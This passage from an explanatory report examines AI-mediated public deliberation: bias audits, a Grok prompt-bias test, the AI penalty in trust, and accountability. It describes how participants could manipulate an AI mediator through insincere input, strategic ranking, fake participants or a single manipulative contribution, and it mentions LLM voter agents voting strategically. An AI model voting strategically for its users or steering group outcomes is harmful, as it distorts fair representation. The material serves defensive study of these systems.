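An audit of this kind still cannot show whether the facilitator's steering caused a difference between groups. Groups without a facilitator are not a neutral standard, because their most talkative members may dominate them. In the Yale experiment, some groups had a rule that nobody could speak twice until everyone had spoken once. The rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points in the first vote, whatever the moderator said, but had no significant effect in the second. If the rule let people hear good arguments that they would otherwise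 have missed, the groups without it had the worse result. An organiser who finds a difference therefore has to read the transcripts to see what caused it.

Audits also apply only to the questions and model version tested. The charity facilitators changed the share of some causes but not others, and nobody had predicted which. An organiser could run a pilot on the real question before the main event and repeat it if the company updates the model.

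Organisers can also publish the facilitator's instructions so that outsiders can test them for bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this kind of test on a button on the social network X that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. X had published the button's instructions, so the researchers could run them on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion rights. They collected 1,170 statements from Grok and had another model classify them. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it.

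The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One guideline asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant. The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, but the researchers traced a bias to a particular sentence. Outsiders could not have done this if the instructions had been secret.

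Publishing the facilitator's prompts works less well when the bias comes from the model's training. The prompts that Parisi and colleagues published contain instructions to be neutral and don't mention women's charities. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise instructed their editing models to preserve the writer's meaning. People outside the organisation therefore need to be able to run the same prompts on the same version of the model and compare the results with those of groups that had no facilitator.

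## Manipulation, trust and accountability

Even an unbiased AI mediator can produce a distorted result if participants do not write what they think. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Habermas Machine's developers acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input. They expect some people would learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

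### Exaggeration and strategic ranking

The critique round gives dissenters a reason to exaggerate, because critiques increased the minority's weight in the group statement. A member might present a small reservation as a fundamental objection. A harsh critique seems likely to move a statement further than a mild one, but Tessler and colleagues did not test this.

Whether exaggeration works depends on how the mediator combines opinions. Suppose five members hold views of 20, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mediator aims for the average, 56. If the first member claims a view of 0, the average falls to 52. If the mediator aimed for the median (the middle view) instead, its target would stay at 60. The first member could change the median only by claiming a view above 60, which would move it further from their real view. But a statement about prisons or taxes covers several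 issues at once, and there may be no single middle view on all of them.

Rankings limit exaggeration too, but people can still gain by ranking insincerely. In the earlier example of the Schulze method, three people ranked the drafts A, B, C, two ranked them B, C, A, and two ranked them C, A, B. Draft A won. The two people who like A least can do better by ranking C first. C then beats both A and B by 4–3, so they get their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them does this, A and C tie.

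In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that picks a winner from rankings will sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking, unless one person's ranking always decides. Language models that vote for people could exploit this too. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test of how often models find a false ranking that helps the voter when one exists, and how often they try when none exists. If some of Habermolt's agents voted strategically and others sincerely, the users with sincere agents would lose influence.

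To rank strategically, people need a good idea of how others will vote. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups wrote and voted in private, which makes strategic ranking hard for one person acting alone. But a coordinated group knows its own members' rankings and can agree on what they will all write.

### Fake participants

An organised campaign used to need either many real people or many copies of the same letter, and officials could easily spot the copies. A language model can now write hundreds of different opinions for invented people. The damage these fake opinions do depends on the rule for combining opinions.

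Suppose 10,000 real people vote online and 48% of them support a proposal. Just over 400 fake supporters would give it a majority. A list of five statements that satisfies justified representation is harder to manipulate, because a group needs a fifth of all participants to be guaranteed a place, which would take 2,500 fake participants. Polis's bridging rule may be easier to exploit, since every cluster has equal influence on a statement's score. If the fake participants voted alike and the software put them in their own cluster, they could lower the score of any statement they chose.

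A single participant may be able to manipulate the mediator itself. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using opinions from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. One manipulative contribution changed the overall stance of a small model's consensus statement in 57.9% of cases, most often when opinion was evenly split. Several defences used together, including screening contributions and training the model to count each side before writing, reduced this to 20.2%. However, they also changed the stance of about 15% of statements that nobody had tried to manipulate.

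Merging statements in stages would limit the damage from a manipulative contribution, because it would at first affect only one table's statement. The drawback is the loss of small minorities' views.

Organisers can also look for suspicious patterns. Zaghouani proposes flagging sudden bursts of contributions and batches with unusually similar wording. But AI writing help also makes honest people's opinions more alike, so such a filter might flag the people who needed help to express themselves. Zaghouani would therefore tell participants how the filter works and let them appeal.

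Identity checks stop one person from posing as 400 people, but not from exaggerating. They don't have to reveal who wrote what, because an organiser can confirm that someone is a resident and then issue an anonymous code. Some people will still stay away because they lack documents or distrust the authorities.

Random selection is a stronger defence, because an invented person cannot receive an invitation and real campaigners cannot attend uninvited. It weakens when few people accept. In the Finnish comparison of moderators, only 671 of the 30,000 people sampled took part. A campaign group making up 0.1% of the population would have about 30 members in such a sample. If they all accepted, they would hold more than 4% of the seats, over 40 times their share of the public.

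### The AI penalty

People also have to be willing to take part in a deliberation that uses AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German adult population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or translating. Three of the six, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a session and what quality they expected, using five statements such as "I trust this process" for the quality rating.

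When AI did the task, respondents were 0.30 points less interested and expected quality to be 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is small relative to the variation in people's answers, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. But the estimates are precise, and the researchers preregistered the design and analysis.

Respondents especially disliked the uses of AI that researchers consider most promising, including summarising contributions, structuring arguments and combining opinions. They were about as happy with AI checking facts as with humans doing so, though models still make factual mistakes. This comparison of individual tasks was exploratory.

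The penalty also varied with people's attitudes to AI. For someone who rated AI's risks one standard deviation above average, the gap in interest was about 0.47 points, compared with 0.13 for someone one standard deviation below average. The gap was also smaller among people who saw AI as beneficial to society or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. Views of technology in general made no difference.

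People who have used such systems are more positive. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials, for example, mostly liked the process. In the published version of their study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that experiments usually pay or require people to take part, so they cannot show who would have declined an invitation. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that the German respondents never saw what the AI produced. Both results can be right, because people may be reluctant to join and still be satisfied afterwards, though those who decline won't find out whether they would have liked it.

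The survey also measured what people said rather than what they did. Income and education did not predict their interest, which is surprising because people with more of both usually take part more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that lack of time or money matters more when people have to attend. The data come from one country in February 2025, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

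A later experiment suggests that a well-designed process can earn trust even from people who dislike its result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested "losers' consent", the willingness of people whose side loses to accept the decision as fair. They recruited 181 people online and showed them decisions about work, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Some participants first explored a map of people whom an AI had interviewed for 45 minutes each. They could hear recordings of them describing their experiences and see how strongly each was likely to support the proposal.

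All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map considered the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's views better. But they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them, perhaps because the map also made divisions more visible. As in the other trials, the participants had already agreed to take part.

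Reassurance alone will probably not persuade sceptics to take part. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government projects. People's existing trust in government and AI, and their concerns about privacy, mattered more.

### Who stays away

The AI penalty is larger among people who worry about AI, so the people who stay away probably differ from those who come. If they didn't, a slightly lower turnout would hardly matter, because an AI-run event can invite more people at little cost.

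Suppose half the public is sceptical about AI, and 10% of both sceptics and non-sceptics would accept an invitation to an event run by humans. If AI moderation reduces acceptance among sceptics to 7%, they make up only 41% of participants. This would hardly change the result on a subject such as farm subsidies, where sceptics and others may hold similar views, but it could change the result much more on AI regulation. If 80% of sceptics and 30% of others want a stricter law, support is 55% among the public but about 51% among participants.

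Inviting ten times as many people does not correct a shortfall of AI sceptics, just as running more groups does not remove a facilitator bias they all share. It would make the wrong figure look more reliable. The gain in scale then comes with a loss of political equality, which is hard to notice if organisers check only age, gender and education. They could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit and invite more sceptics to make up the shortfall. They could also offer some groups a human moderator, which would help detect facilitator bias as well.

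AI could also bring in people whom ordinary consultations exclude. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Their system turned a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies "were expected to live". People who can't understand an invitation will not accept it, whether a human or an AI moderates the event. So AI may exclude some people and include others, but nobody has measured both effects in the same population.

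### Control over the model, the prompt and the rule

Whoever runs an AI-mediated deliberation has to choose a model, write its instructions and decide how to combine opinions. Each choice can change the result. Different models find different themes in the same comment, a single guideline in a prompt can produce a slant, and choosing the five most popular statements can give the largest bloc every place on the list.

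Public authorities are supposed to make these choices, but Weinberg argues that parliaments and local governments seldom have staff who can evaluate such tools, so they depend on private suppliers. The authority writes a loose specification, the supplier interprets it liberally, and the authority waives or barely uses its right to inspect the system. A supplier can also change how its product works, or withdraw it. There are international norms for monitoring election technology, but no equivalent for AI in deliberation.

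Weinberg recommends hiring technical staff, funding open-source platforms and making regular audits a condition of renewing contracts. He would also have independent testers check whether a tool preserves uncommon views as well as human summarisers do, and would ban public use of any tool that fails. The test is demanding but useful, because it compares tools with human summarisers instead of requiring a perfect summary, which is impossible. Testing would be expensive for large consultations, because people would have to summarise thousands of contributions for comparison.

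Participants need to know about these choices too. Organisers should publish them before the event so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the opinions.

### Contesting how the system represents you

A participant cannot tell from a published prompt what happened to their own contribution. Weinberg imagines a state consultation on healthcare with 15,000 responses in three languages. Many Spanish speakers write about care for undocumented residents, and the summary puts their concern under "access and affordability". Neither they nor the organisers can easily find the error. Weinberg proposes returning every AI-written summary to participants for correction before officials see it.

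Fulay and colleagues' system shows participants where the AI has placed them on the map and which parts of their interview others will see. A button lets them correct the AI's prediction of their view. Participants can easily catch mistakes this way, but only if they check. On Habermolt, few users had ever revised an opinion that their agent wrote.

Zaghouani's proposal for accountable deliberation would let participants challenge the wording of the group's statement. A challenger would explain the problem in up to 100 words and receive two or three alternative wordings. The target for reviewing each challenge would be four hours, and unresolved disputes would go to a human facilitator. A random subset of participants would then review the revised statement before everyone voted on it, and the vote would require a minimum turnout.

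Zaghouani's example is a deliberation on urban transport with 200 participants, 12 of whom care most about access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits their main point, that vehicles must accommodate wheelchairs. One of them challenges the clause and chooses a better wording. The process works well here because the group objects to an omission that others have no reason to defend.

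The system would protect the same 12 people less well in a real conflict. A facilitator could veto a statement, but participants could force the organisers to reconsider one only if, for example, 20% of active participants asked for it, and the 12 make up 6%. If the other 188 did not want to pay for wheelchair access, the system could ensure that the statement recorded the 12 people's objection, but the majority could still vote for the statement.

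The process would also take a lot of staff time at a large event. Zaghouani estimates that for 50,000 participants, computing costs would be about $800, but tracing and testing the sources of each clause would take 30 hours of processing, and facilitators would need more than 24 hours for their review. If only 1% of participants made one challenge each and a tenth of those challenges needed ten minutes of a facilitator's time, that would add more than eight hours. People may also write less openly if others can trace a sentence back to them. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose how much of the tracing information others can see.

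### Whether officials must respond

Even an accurate and thoroughly challenged statement achieves little if officials can ignore it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025) proposes "Democracy Levels", a scale of how much power an authority gives away. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues designed the scale for decisions about AI, including companies' decisions, but it fits any public body that consults people.

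| Level | What the democratic process does | What the authority can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | Use it, reinterpret it or ignore it |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Choose when to hold a process and on what |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | Set the condition and the subject |
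| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Nothing alone within that subject |

Bowling Green's consultation was at level 1, since volunteers reworked the results and the county could choose among them. The AI company Anthropic also ran a level 1 experiment, in which it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model and then used some of those principles. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, is at level 4 for those decisions but only at level 1 when it advises on policy.

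A high level does not make a process democratic. Meta did not design the Oversight Board to represent the public, for example. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether it represents the people affected, whether outsiders can understand and check it, and whether it can withstand strategic behaviour. They also ask how it would cope with false claims of manipulation, which could discredit an honest result. They warn that binding an authority to a poor process can be worse than only asking for advice.

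Power also affects how people behave. A group that would not bother to invent 400 participants for an advisory consultation might do so for a binding one. An organiser therefore needs stronger identity checks or random selection before moving from level 1 to level 3, and cannot assume that people will be as honest as participants in experiments have been.

Authorities that will not go beyond level 1 could still agree to respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. Weinberg suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to compare what participants recommended with what officials later did, and publish the results. In Bowling Green, such a record would have shown residents how their votes affected the nine priorities. Zaghouani says that an AI-mediated process is inappropriate if participants have no real influence on the outcome, because organisers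 could use its displays of diversity to give a false appearance of consent.

### The critique of depoliticisation

Some critics think better safeguards would not solve the deeper problem. In a 2025 article summarised by Zaghouani, Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández object to technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve political problems. They argue that it depoliticises public life by replacing political action with optimised text, and that it bypasses the intermediaries between citizens and the state, such as parties, unions and local associations.

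A dispute over rent control shows what they fear. Landlords and tenants may understand each other perfectly and still want different things, because lower rents benefit tenants at landlords' expense. Both might endorse a statement in favour of affordable housing that would leave rents unchanged. Tenants who want lower rents may need to organise, campaign and win a vote, and a system that collects private opinions one at a time does not help them find one another.

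This is a strong objection to replacing politics with AI mediation, but a weaker one to using AI mediation as one part of politics. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, for example, Polis did not replace the organised interests, because the company and the taxi trade could still argue over the results in public.

The criticism also complicates defences against manipulation. If a union asks 1,000 members to submit the same demand, software that looks for similar wording might treat the submissions as an attack. But the members are real people who have chosen to act together, which is a normal part of democratic politics. Organisers could let groups submit arguments openly under the group's name, with a count of the verified members who support them, and still randomly select the people who weigh those arguments.
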